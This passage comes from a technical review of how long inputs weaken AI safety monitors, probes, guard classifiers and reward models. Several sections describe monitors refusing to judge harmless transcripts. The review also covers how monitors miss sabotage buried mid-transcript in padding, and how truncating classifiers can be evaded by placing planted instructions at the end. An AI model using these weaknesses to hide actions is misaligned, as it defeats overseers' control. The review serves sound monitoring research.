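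The embedding results also suggest that drift may not be the full explanation. Switching to the long bank raised the embedding branch's AUROC by 0.11, even though its encoder cuts every text at 256 tokens. Much of that gain probably came from the content of the long examples, which may resemble the long test prompts in subject or style. Some of the activation branch's improvement could have the same cause.

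### Measuring drift

Ronchetti also measured drift directly, using inputs from the answer-checking task. For each range of lengths, Ronchetti averaged the activations of correct answers and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the average for correct answers in the short bank. A similarity of 1 means that the two averages point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

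| Model | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | More than 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The activations of longer inputs clearly differ from those of short ones, but length may not be the only reason. The bank of short inputs came entirely from one dataset, HaluEval, while the test inputs came from several, including medical and financial texts. In both models, medium inputs are also less similar to the short bank than long inputs are. If length alone caused the drift, similarity should have kept falling as inputs grew.

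The similarity measure is also very sensitive to any shift shared by all longer inputs, even one unrelated to correctness. Rescaling subtracts the bank's overall average, so what remains of the short bank's average for correct answers is mainly its difference from incorrect ones, and a shared shift can lower the similarity sharply. A trained probe that ignores the direction of that shift would be unaffected. The figures are therefore more useful for explaining why a nearest-neighbour method performs poorly with a short bank than for predicting how other probes will behave. A cleaner test would add different amounts of neutral material to the same text and measure how the activations change.

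The audit cites Kale and Vishwanath for the claim that activations shift systematically with length, but in their study of planted instructions, they instead tested whether a classifier could pass the usual evaluation without reading any activations. The classifier used seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to that of the real probes. Four numbers describing position reached 0.80 to 0.86 by themselves. Three length measurements accounted for the rest, because planted instructions make a tool output longer.

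If the harmful training examples are longer than the harmless ones, a probe can learn to use length as evidence of harm, and will then flag long harmless inputs. This can happen even if the activations carry a clear signal of harm. When Kale and Vishwanath held the point in the conversation fixed, the AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

Much of the benefit of the new training data came from harmless examples taken at the same moments as the attacks. In applications that the probes had trained on, adding these examples alone cut the false alarm rate at those moments from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of harmless examples from other points in the conversations cut it only to 45%. By the same logic, a developer who adds long attacks to a probe's training data should also add harmless texts of similar length and format.

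## Language models that judge long agent transcripts

Unlike a probe, a monitor needs no training, so a developer can change what it flags by rewording its prompt. Its performance on long transcripts depends mostly on the underlying model, which the developer usually cannot change.

### From a transcript to a suspicion score

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model together with a prompt. Its monitors read the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning. The monitor writes out its own reasoning and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program then extracts. If the program finds no valid number, for instance because the monitor refused to answer, it records a 5. Refusals are therefore flagged only if the operator sets the threshold for flagging at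 5 or lower.

The prompt also has to explain the scale. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), whose monitors judge an agent's planned steps, defines 0 as certainty that nothing is wrong, 100 as certainty that something is, and 50 as no indication either way. Its prompt also suggests treating the score as a probability, which conflicts with that definition of 50 when harm is rare. If one session in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with no indication either way should answer 0.1, not 50. If monitors follow the definition of 50 instead, one that becomes less certain as transcripts grow would move towards 50, raising the scores of harmless sessions and lowering those of harmful ones.

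A developer can set the threshold on harmless sessions to meet a target false-positive rate, as *Back to Basics* (2026) does, but short scales make this hard. If 3% of harmless sessions score 4 or 5 out of 5, and 0.5% score 5, a developer who can tolerate 1% false positives can flag only the 5s and misses every harmful session that scored 4. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to reword the prompt to change how often it flags. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* found that a ten-point scale did much better than yes-or-no verdicts at low false-positive rates.

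### Dangerous actions in very long coding sessions

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on much longer transcripts. Its title echoes *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), which showed that language models perform worse as their input grows, even at tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words.

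They built two kinds of test. For the obvious one, they took a harmless session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a malicious instruction to one of the agent's commands. It either sent the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. For the subtle one, they took transcripts from MonitorBench in which an agent disables a firewall, and added harmless Claude Code sessions either only before the original transcript or both before and after it.

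The prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. It listed the kinds of harm to flag, gave advice on legitimate activities and required a true or false answer on the first line. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure this rate precisely, so their comparisons of one model across lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models.

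On the subtle test, the three models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless work than in the original transcripts. These multiples can mislead because they omit the starting miss rates. A doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. The model whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have missed the action in no more than 3.3% of the original transcripts, since a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

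With 500,000 tokens of padding before the harmful transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that did not reason before answering caught only 5% of the attacks. If it still flagged up to 2% of clean transcripts, it did little better than random flagging. Padding also reduced the share of attacks caught by Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers, but the drop was much smaller.

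The obvious actions were hardest to detect in the middle of a transcript, especially for the monitor that did not reason. Guard models have the same weakness at much shorter lengths. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar U-shaped curve when language models retrieve facts from long texts, with a larger drop in languages other than English.

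The position of the attacks, which were mostly at the beginning or near the end, may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did so well as a monitor on the very long prompts that Kramár's group used. A test that places harmful text only near the start or end can make a monitor look much less sensitive to length than it is.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Whether padding removes evidence of harm or only makes it harder to use has a mathematical answer. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives a limit on what any monitor can achieve from a single transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of harmless transcripts, P₁ that of harmful ones, and A the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts let through, is then

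½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all choices of A. It is 0 when harmful and harmless transcripts have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions do not overlap.

If a test adds the same kind of harmless work to harmful and harmless transcripts, and a careful reader could tell where the added part begins and ends, the total variation distance between the two groups stays the same. An ideal monitor would then perform as well as before. By this argument, the extra misses on the padded MonitorBench transcripts come from how the models read them, since the padding left the evidence in place.

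True-or-false answers reported without a false-positive rate at each length don't show whether a new threshold would help, because the scores may have shifted or the model may have become worse at telling unsafe transcripts from safe ones.

### Reasoning, reminders and training

Allowing more reasoning usually raised recall in Martin and Roger's tests. The required format helps explain why, since a monitor without extended thinking must give its verdict before writing anything else about the transcript. But Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when it had one, and a larger budget did not help GPT-5.4 on MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front.

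This is more encouraging than the results for guards that reason, such as AprielGuard, whose recall on long texts fell when it reasoned first. One possible explanation is that frontier models are better at using their reasoning to review a transcript step by step.

The models could often identify an obvious malicious action when the transcript stopped right after it, so Martin and Roger followed every tool call with a reminder to look for malicious actions. The reminders raised detection of the obvious actions but did not help with the subtle ones, at least with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Reminders might also make a monitor flag more harmless transcripts, so an operator should check the false-positive rate with the reminders in place before relying on them.

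Running the monitor several times as the session grows also helped, because a run can then come soon after a harmful action. Each run covers the whole session so far, whereas chunked monitoring scores pieces separately. But false alarms accumulate over the runs. Ten independent runs with a false-positive rate of 2% each would flag 18% of harmless sessions, though runs that share most of their text would probably flag fewer.

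Fine-tuning helped less. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 65,000-token monitoring tasks. Training on real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted greatly improved results on very similar tests, but the change on padded MonitorBench transcripts was not statistically significant. A second training set used artificial business logs, such as a record of spending approvals, and the policy the entries had to follow. It helped slightly with the obvious actions and made results on MonitorBench worse. The gains on similar tests suggest that models can learn to read long transcripts better than they do by default, but the gains did not carry over to subtler harm with either training set.

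### Suspicion of harmless transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem at much shorter lengths. Its monitors gave higher suspicion scores to harmless transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens than to harmful ones.

The agent in the tests reads a user's emails to work out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The transcripts come from ShadeArena, a benchmark for monitoring agents, and the team lengthened them by inserting extra email and file searches. The team created four kinds of violation, in which the agent pays a recipient whose address is slightly wrong, pays the wrong person for a named role, splits a prohibited payment into smaller ones, or spends from a category the user has ruled out. Each harmful transcript has a counterpart without the violation. The transcripts fall into six length buckets, from under 10,000 tokens to over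 50,000, with violations at the beginning, middle or end. There are 20 transcripts for every combination of length and position.

Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, served as monitors. Each wrote out its thoughts and then gave a score from 1 to 5. The team's main measure is the suspicion gap,

Δ = mean score of harmful transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap fell to almost zero above 50,000 tokens. It fell most steeply for wrong addresses and split payments. For the other two violations, the gap was small at every length, so transcript length had little to do with the monitor's difficulty in detecting them.

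Yang's team prefers the gap to AUROC, arguing that AUROC does not capture paranoia. But the gap also misses some things, as the table of four invented monitors shows. Its last two columns assume that the operator flags scores of 3 and above.

| Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Suspicion gap | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
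| All 3 | All 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| All 2 | All 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| All 1 | Half 1, half 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 50% | 0% |

The second monitor flags every transcript at this threshold, yet it has the same gap as the first. The gap shrinks only if harmless scores rise more than harmful ones. If harmless transcripts outranked harmful ones, AUROC would fall below 0.5. A gap near zero is still a bad sign because it usually means the two groups overlap heavily, but the operator also needs the false-positive rate and recall.

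### What changed along with length

The extra material also changed what the transcripts contained. The table gives the share of each transcript that Yang and colleagues had added.

| Length in tokens | Wrong address | Wrong person | Split payment | Ruled-out category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 15% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 6% | 9% | 25% |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 10% | 2% | 8% | 36% |
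| 30,000 to 40,000 | 47% | 47% | 9% | 48% |
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 56% | 54% | 7% | 52% |
| Over 50,000 | 58% | 53% | 6% | 53% |

In the first two tasks, the share of padding jumps to nearly half at 30,000 tokens, the length beyond which the team reports paranoia, so length and padding change together. The padding could raise suspicion by itself, since it makes the agent search emails and files for reasons unrelated to its task. The monitor's instructions are also inconsistent about such searches. They state that reading available information is never suspicious, but describe a score of 4 partly as information gathering "that serves no apparent purpose for the main task". A monitor that followed the second instruction would give a padded harmless transcript a high score regardless of its length.

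Split payments are an exception. Added material makes up only 6% of the longest transcripts in that task, so the padding can't explain much of the collapse. Those transcripts may be long because the team started from longer originals, which may also differ in content. A cleaner test would add ordinary, purposeful work to the same transcript in steps, as Martin and Roger did with real coding sessions.

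### The ledger

Yang's team tried to close the gap by dividing the monitor's work between two prompts. One model reads the full transcript and fills in a ledger, a short structured record of relevant facts. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong address, for example, the ledger records the task, the address the agent used and whether it matches the user's instruction. A second model reads only the ledger and gives a score from 1 to 5.

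With Sonnet 4.5, the method kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts. All seven models improved at detecting spending from a ruled-out category, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest, gained little on the harder tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method restores calibration in all the models is stronger than these results support.

The gap also makes the ledger look better than it may be. In three of the four tasks, the ledger contains a verdict of pass or fail, and the second model's instructions assign a 1 to a pass and at least a 4 to a fail. If every fail gets a 4, then

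Δ = (1 + 3 × recall) − (1 + 3 × false-positive rate) = 3 × (recall − false-positive rate)

Recall and the false-positive rate here refer to the ledger's verdict. A gap of 1.5 would then mean that they differ by only 50 percentage points, for example 60% recall with a 10% false-positive rate. That is an improvement on a gap of zero, but an operator with thousands of harmless sessions a day could not act on every flag.

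It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing the work, because the original monitor looks for any suspicious behaviour, while each ledger prompt specifies what to check. Xu tested the effect of such a hint on its own by asking nine models to notice when a chatbot gave a user a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type as a delivery address. Their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when the prompt told them to check whether the value suited the field. A fair comparison would have given Yang's original monitor the same question as the ledger. The specific questions also narrow what the ledger covers, so an operator would need one for every kind of harm that matters.

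Without the ledger, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to judge transcripts in which an agent split up payments, apparently taking them for requests to help with money laundering. It refused every such transcript of up to 40,000 tokens and 80 to 87% of the longer ones. The ledger prompt's neutral wording prevented these refusals, but it was sometimes so neutral that the second model no longer recognised the payment pattern as harmful and gave it a low score.

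### Whether the findings conflict

One study found that monitors miss more harm in long transcripts. The other, whose tests differed in nearly every respect, found that monitors rate harmless transcripts as more suspicious when they are long.

| | Martin and Roger | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Longest transcripts | More than 800,000 tokens | Just over 50,000 tokens |
| Padding | Harmless coding sessions | Inserted email and file searches |
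| Harm | A dangerous command | Payments that break the user's instructions |
| Models | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seven Claude models, 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Output | True or false | Score from 1 to 5 |
| Main measure | Missed harmful actions | Difference between mean scores |

A monitor can recognise a command that disables a firewall from the command alone, but it can identify a wrong payment only by comparing it with an instruction that may be tens of thousands of tokens away. If it fails to retrieve that instruction, it should be less confident about every payment, including the correct ones.

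Both findings could describe the same monitor. Suppose its average scores on short transcripts are 1.5 out of 5 for harmless ones and 4.2 for harmful ones. On long transcripts, the averages move to 2.7 and 2.6. Measured by the suspicion gap, the monitor has become paranoid, because harmless transcripts now score slightly higher than harmful ones. An operator who flags only scores of 4 and above would see few false alarms and many more misses. Neither study tested whether this happens, but the drift towards the middle of the scale would produce both results. In that case, lowering the threshold would mostly replace misses with false alarms.

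### Differences between models

An average over several monitors can hide large differences between them. Xu tested seven models as monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Each model received two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them, and had to decide whether one customer's private data had leaked into another's session. Average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but only Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 72B got worse, losing up to 39 points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. Nothing in the two declining models' results on short transcripts predicted the drop.

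The same test included a control in which the monitors saw only one run. In this control, leaking and harmless runs produced identical transcripts by design, and average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 50% at every length. An operator who finds that a monitor's accuracy is near 50% on long transcripts should therefore check its accuracy on short ones before blaming length.

Longer sessions can also be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to how a language model reads. In *StepShield* (2026), which measures how often a detector catches a rogue agent early, a language-model judge scored 0.71 on sessions of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on sessions of 15 to 20. A static analyser, which has no attention mechanism for long input to dilute, also fell, from 0.34 to 0.18, so some of the judge's decline probably reflects harder sessions. Too much history also seemed to lower the judge's score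 slightly, from 0.59 when it was given the five preceding steps to 0.55 when it was given all of them.

Newer models have since replaced the three that Martin and Roger tested. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (November 2026) used two of them to judge conversations between AI agents. The judges had to find the messages that researchers had planted to cause unwanted behaviour. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 that it answered, but it refused the other 741. Counting its refusals as misses would lower its success rate from 100% to 71%.

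These results show that current models can find harmful messages in a transcript almost perfectly when the task assumes there are some to find. Monitoring agents is harder, because most sessions contain nothing harmful and the monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm at all. Both models did much worse at predicting whether an agent went on to act, scoring close to chance within the harmful conversations alone. Near-perfect retrieval is therefore weak evidence that either model would keep its false-positive rate and recall steady after 800,000 tokens of harmless work.

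## Reward models and length

Reward models score answers for quality, not harm. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to write answers that earn a high reward. Many reward models favour longer answers regardless of quality. Many also judge answers less accurately when a long document or conversation comes before them.

### Learning from pairs of answers

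To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask annotators which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the rewards of the two answers, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training minimizes the loss

L = −ln P(chosen answer preferred)

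which pushes the reward of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, as with a guard's two logits. Rewards of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of zero does not mark a boundary between good and bad answers. Calibration therefore applies to comparisons between answers. The probabilities should match how often annotators prefer each answer, and length alone should not change which answer gets the higher reward.

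Some reward models are language models with an added layer that outputs a number. Others, called generative reward models or judges, write out a score or a choice between answers.

### Longer answers and higher rewards

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and used them for RLHF. The correlations in the table are across eight answers to the same prompt.

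| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

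Annotators preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models learned a strong preference for length. To measure its effect on training, the team sorted answers into 20-token length buckets and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each bucket. On general questions, almost none of the reward gain remained. More of it remained on technical questions, where answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

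The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, the resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for one trained with the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers. But the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot won only 48% of the time, so that bias does not fully explain the result.

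Removing the length bias from the training data was difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that chosen answers were not longer on average, the correlation between length and reward disappeared on general questions, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On conversations, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict which answer annotators preferred, while an additional loss separates them:

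L = |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Developers then discard the length score and train the chatbot with the quality score. This method reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

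Accuracy varied much more across the test pairs. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where annotators had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than guessing, where they had preferred the shorter one. The loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, so it may not remove a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Some more recent reward models favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older model rewarded verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), many models strongly favoured shorter answers on a benchmark where they had to pick the answer that better fits a supplied text. They did well when the better answer was more concise and much worse when it was more complete. A developer therefore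 has to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

### Subtracting the expected reward

A developer can also correct length bias after scoring, without retraining the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats a reward as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus or penalty that depends only on length.

The method starts with a batch of scored answers. For each answer, it estimates the expected reward at that length by fitting a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers that lie far from the line, so that a few unusual ones do not distort the estimate. Finally, it subtracts the expected reward:

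calibrated reward = reward − expected reward at that length

Suppose answers of 800 characters receive 1.2 on average, and answers of 2,400 characters receive 2.3. A reward model compares one answer of each length:

| Answer | Length in characters | Reward | Expected reward | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 2,400 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Before calibration, the model prefers B with 62% probability. Afterwards it prefers A with 65% probability, because A is much better than a typical answer of its length, while B is only slightly better.

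Across 33 reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a fixed penalty per character, it raised scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of short answer pairs, by 3.1 points on average. Scores fell for four models, by at most about one point. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on a single processor.

Part of the gain comes from the benchmark itself. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of RewardBench right, so any correction that favours short answers tends to raise the score. Huang, Qiu and colleagues got the best results by subtracting 1.4 times the expected reward, which more than removes the bias and creates a preference for short answers.

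Their training experiments provide better evidence. Using calibrated rewards to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters raised its length-adjusted win rate from 41.0% to 50.5%. The average length of its answers fell from 2,438 to 1,858 characters.

Subtracting a length-based correction from the reward can change the order of two answers only if their lengths differ, so it cannot help a reward model that no longer separates the scores of good and bad answers of the same length.

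### When the longer answer is better

The method assumes that quality does not depend on length, but a longer answer may contain more useful information. If B answers a request for detailed instructions, part of the 1.1-point difference in expected reward may reflect higher quality. The calibration would then remove that part along with the bias.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues let the developer multiply the expected reward by a constant before subtracting it. In the example, B still wins if the constant is below about 0.45. To choose the constant, the developer needs labelled pairs that resemble the answers the model will score.

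*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues as evidence that overcorrecting for length can do harm. In that study, balanced training data and two-output reward models both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A correlation near zero is therefore a poor target if length and quality are related.

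Controlled tests are designed to separate the effect of length from that of quality. *One Bias After Another* uses mathematics questions because a correct answer can be a single number or a long explanation. The researchers asked a model to expand correct answers to an average of 477 words without changing the result. Under their standard, length may have some effect, but verbosity alone must not make the reward model prefer an incorrect answer. This method isolates length better than comparing naturally occurring pairs of answers, although it covers only questions where the extra text adds little.

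Length also tends to come with other features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one such bias can redirect training towards another. For example, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for longer answers might start to use more headings.

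### Long documents before the answer

Even when two answers are equally long, a reward model may have to check them against a long document. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench to test this. The benchmark has 1,900 items with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, covering tasks such as question answering, summarization and code. In about half of the items, a judge chooses the better of two answers. The table shows accuracy on these pairs by context length in tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

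| Model | 4k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Con-J-Qwen2 7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2 7B, after long-context training | 65.4% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
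| Qwen3 8B, after long-context training | 60.3% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Many judges stopped following the required output format on long inputs, as WildGuard did in the guard benchmark, so an accuracy of 0.8% does not mean that the judge reliably chose the worse answer. Con-J-Qwen2 7B also has a native context limit of 32,000 tokens.

The rise to about 81% for the two strongest untrained models is misleading too, because the mix of tasks changes with length, and so does their difficulty. In the benchmark as a whole, questions about a single document make up 4% of the items at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000. Summaries and safety questions make up 60% at 4,000 tokens.

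A smaller experiment held the type of task fixed, with 150 pairs in each length range. Most judges were accurate below 1,000 tokens, but the accuracy of all four in the main comparison fell below 50% at 4,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.9% at that length on the full benchmark, so judges do not always fail at 4,000 tokens. The judges' explanations also sometimes contradicted their choices.

The training remedy has two stages. To create reliable labels for long inputs, the team first finds the passages needed to judge the answers and gives only those to a strong model. The team then restores the surrounding text and trains the judge to reach the same verdict on the full input. In the second stage, several strong models score each answer separately, and the team trains the judge to prefer explanations that agree with the consensus over ones that contradict it.

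At 128,000 tokens, this training raised the accuracy of Con-J-Qwen2 7B from 0.8% to 73.9%. A model that gave readable verdicts at random would score about 50%, so much of the improvement may come from better formatting. Accuracy on short inputs barely changed for this model but fell from 81.5% to 78.1% for Qwen3 8B. Reward models that output a number gained only about two points from similar training, partly because they were already accurate.

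The same group's *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges evaluate models that process long material in pieces and keep running notes. Each judge receives the original material, which is 8,000 to 128,000 tokens long, and two sets of notes with the results they led to. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 13 judges, choosing the better set in 74.8% of 2,400 pairs.

Opus 4.5's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on the kind of error. In the reasoning tasks, it was right 91 to 93% of the time when the worse notes came from material with key information missing, but only 48 to 53% of the time, which is about chance, when the worse notes had irrelevant information added. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but averaging accuracy over both kinds of error would hide such a weakness in any judge.

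Some developers avoid long-context judges where they can. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says judges become less reliable as the context grows and describes training tasks that do not need a judge. The developers get the correct answer from a database query and write the underlying facts into long documents among distracting material. This works for questions with checkable answers, but a database query cannot determine whether an unfamiliar request is harmful.

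### From comparing answers to detecting harm

A developer could apply the same subtraction to a safety classifier's scores, but should estimate the expected score at each length from harmless texts only. If long texts in the sample are more often harmful, subtracting an average over all texts would also remove part of the score that reflects real danger. Subtraction corrects only the average, so if the scores of harmless texts become more spread out as length grows, a single threshold will still produce different false-positive rates at different lengths.

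The length bias may run in a different direction for safety. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model to score harmlessness and found that its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, so longer answers tended to be rated less safe. Some of this correlation is probably warranted, since a short refusal is usually harmless. But flagging every answer below a fixed reward might still catch too many long harmless ones.

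Accuracy on pairs can also make a reward model look better at detecting harm than it is. Suppose a harmful phrase lowers an answer's reward by 0.2, while the rewards of unrelated answers vary with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model always ranks two answers correctly if they differ only in that phrase, but its AUROC is 0.56 when it ranks harmful answers against unrelated harmless ones. If dilution reduced the effect to 0.02, accuracy on the matched pairs would stay at 100%, but AUROC would fall to 0.51. A safety classifier usually has no harmless copy of the text to compare against.

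In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs of answers to test how length affects safety judgments. For 100 prompts, they generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted a harmful phrase into one copy of each answer and a similar harmless phrase at the same point in the other. A Skywork reward model that outputs a numerical score had roughly constant accuracy as answers grew longer, but was more accurate when the harmful phrase was near the end. GPT-4o, used as a judge, generally became less accurate with length and was least accurate when the phrase was in the middle.

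It is unclear whether the test dilutes the harmful text as answers get longer. According to the paper, the number of insertions grows with length, which would keep the harmful share constant. But the total of 7,200 pairs, including a parallel test with factual errors, is exactly what one insertion per pair would give, with one position for every 1,000 tokens. In that case, the harmful share falls eightfold between the shortest and longest answers, and the Skywork result is more impressive. Either way, accuracy on matched pairs does not show whether one threshold would work at every length.

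*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is closer to agent monitoring because it asks reward models to compare two complete records of an agent's work on the same request. It includes a safety category and groups results by number of turns. It too gives the model an alternative to compare against, which an operator watching a single session would not have.

Long-RewardBench has 140 safety pairs, 107 of them in the 4,000-token group and none above 16,000 tokens. Long-context training raised the accuracy of Con-J-Qwen2 7B on these pairs from 32.5% to 61.4%. *LongRM* does not break down the safety results by length, and its strong results at 128,000 tokens come from other tasks.

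## Splitting long inputs and adjusting for length

Many safety classifiers can't read a long text all at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* models, two small classifiers that detect jailbreaks and planted instructions, have a context window of 512 tokens, or just under 400 words, according to their documentation. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel.

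### Truncation

The simpler option is to cut off whatever doesn't fit. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran 14 detectors of planted instructions as their documentation describes. Their input limits range from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Only four, Sheltron and three versions of Prompt Guard, scored long inputs in windows, while the other ten scored only the beginning.

If a harmful passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in a 10,000-token document, a classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens sees it about 5% of the time. An attacker who knows the limit can evade the classifier every time by putting the passage at the end. The false-positive rate doesn't rise with length, so monitoring it won't reveal the problem. Changing the threshold won't help, because the score contains no information about the unread text.

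### How windows work

Splitting the text into windows lets the classifier read all of it. The operator chooses a window size W and an overlap V, and each window starts W − V tokens after the previous one. A text of N tokens then needs

n = ⌈(N − V) / (W − V)⌉

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. Sheltron's documentation specifies windows that start every 768 tokens, and its limit is 1,024, so neighbouring windows share 256 tokens. A 10,000-token text needs 13 such windows, compared with 10 without overlap.

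Overlapping the windows can keep a passage whole when it would otherwise be split at a boundary. With 512-token windows and no overlap, a boundary cuts through a randomly placed 200-token passage 39% of the time, so no window contains all of it. If the overlap is at least as long as the passage, at least one window always contains the whole passage.

When a text is split into windows, the last one may be very short, which can cause false alarms. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 guards on legal contracts. In one experiment with extracts of different lengths, Prompt Guard 1 flagged harmless 64-token extracts 37 percentage points more often than 96-token ones. In the main tests, the team therefore balanced the lengths of the last two windows whenever the final one would have been less than half full.

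Flagging a text if any window crosses the threshold is the same as pooling by the highest score. An operator can also average all the scores, or apply a top-k rule, which uses only the k highest. One top-k rule flags a text if its third-highest score crosses the threshold.

The table compares these rules on texts of 64 independent windows, using the same bell curves as before. Harmless windows have a mean score of 0, and each rule's threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The columns give recall for three kinds of harmful text.

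| Score used | One window with mean 4 | Eight windows with mean 2 | All 64 windows with mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
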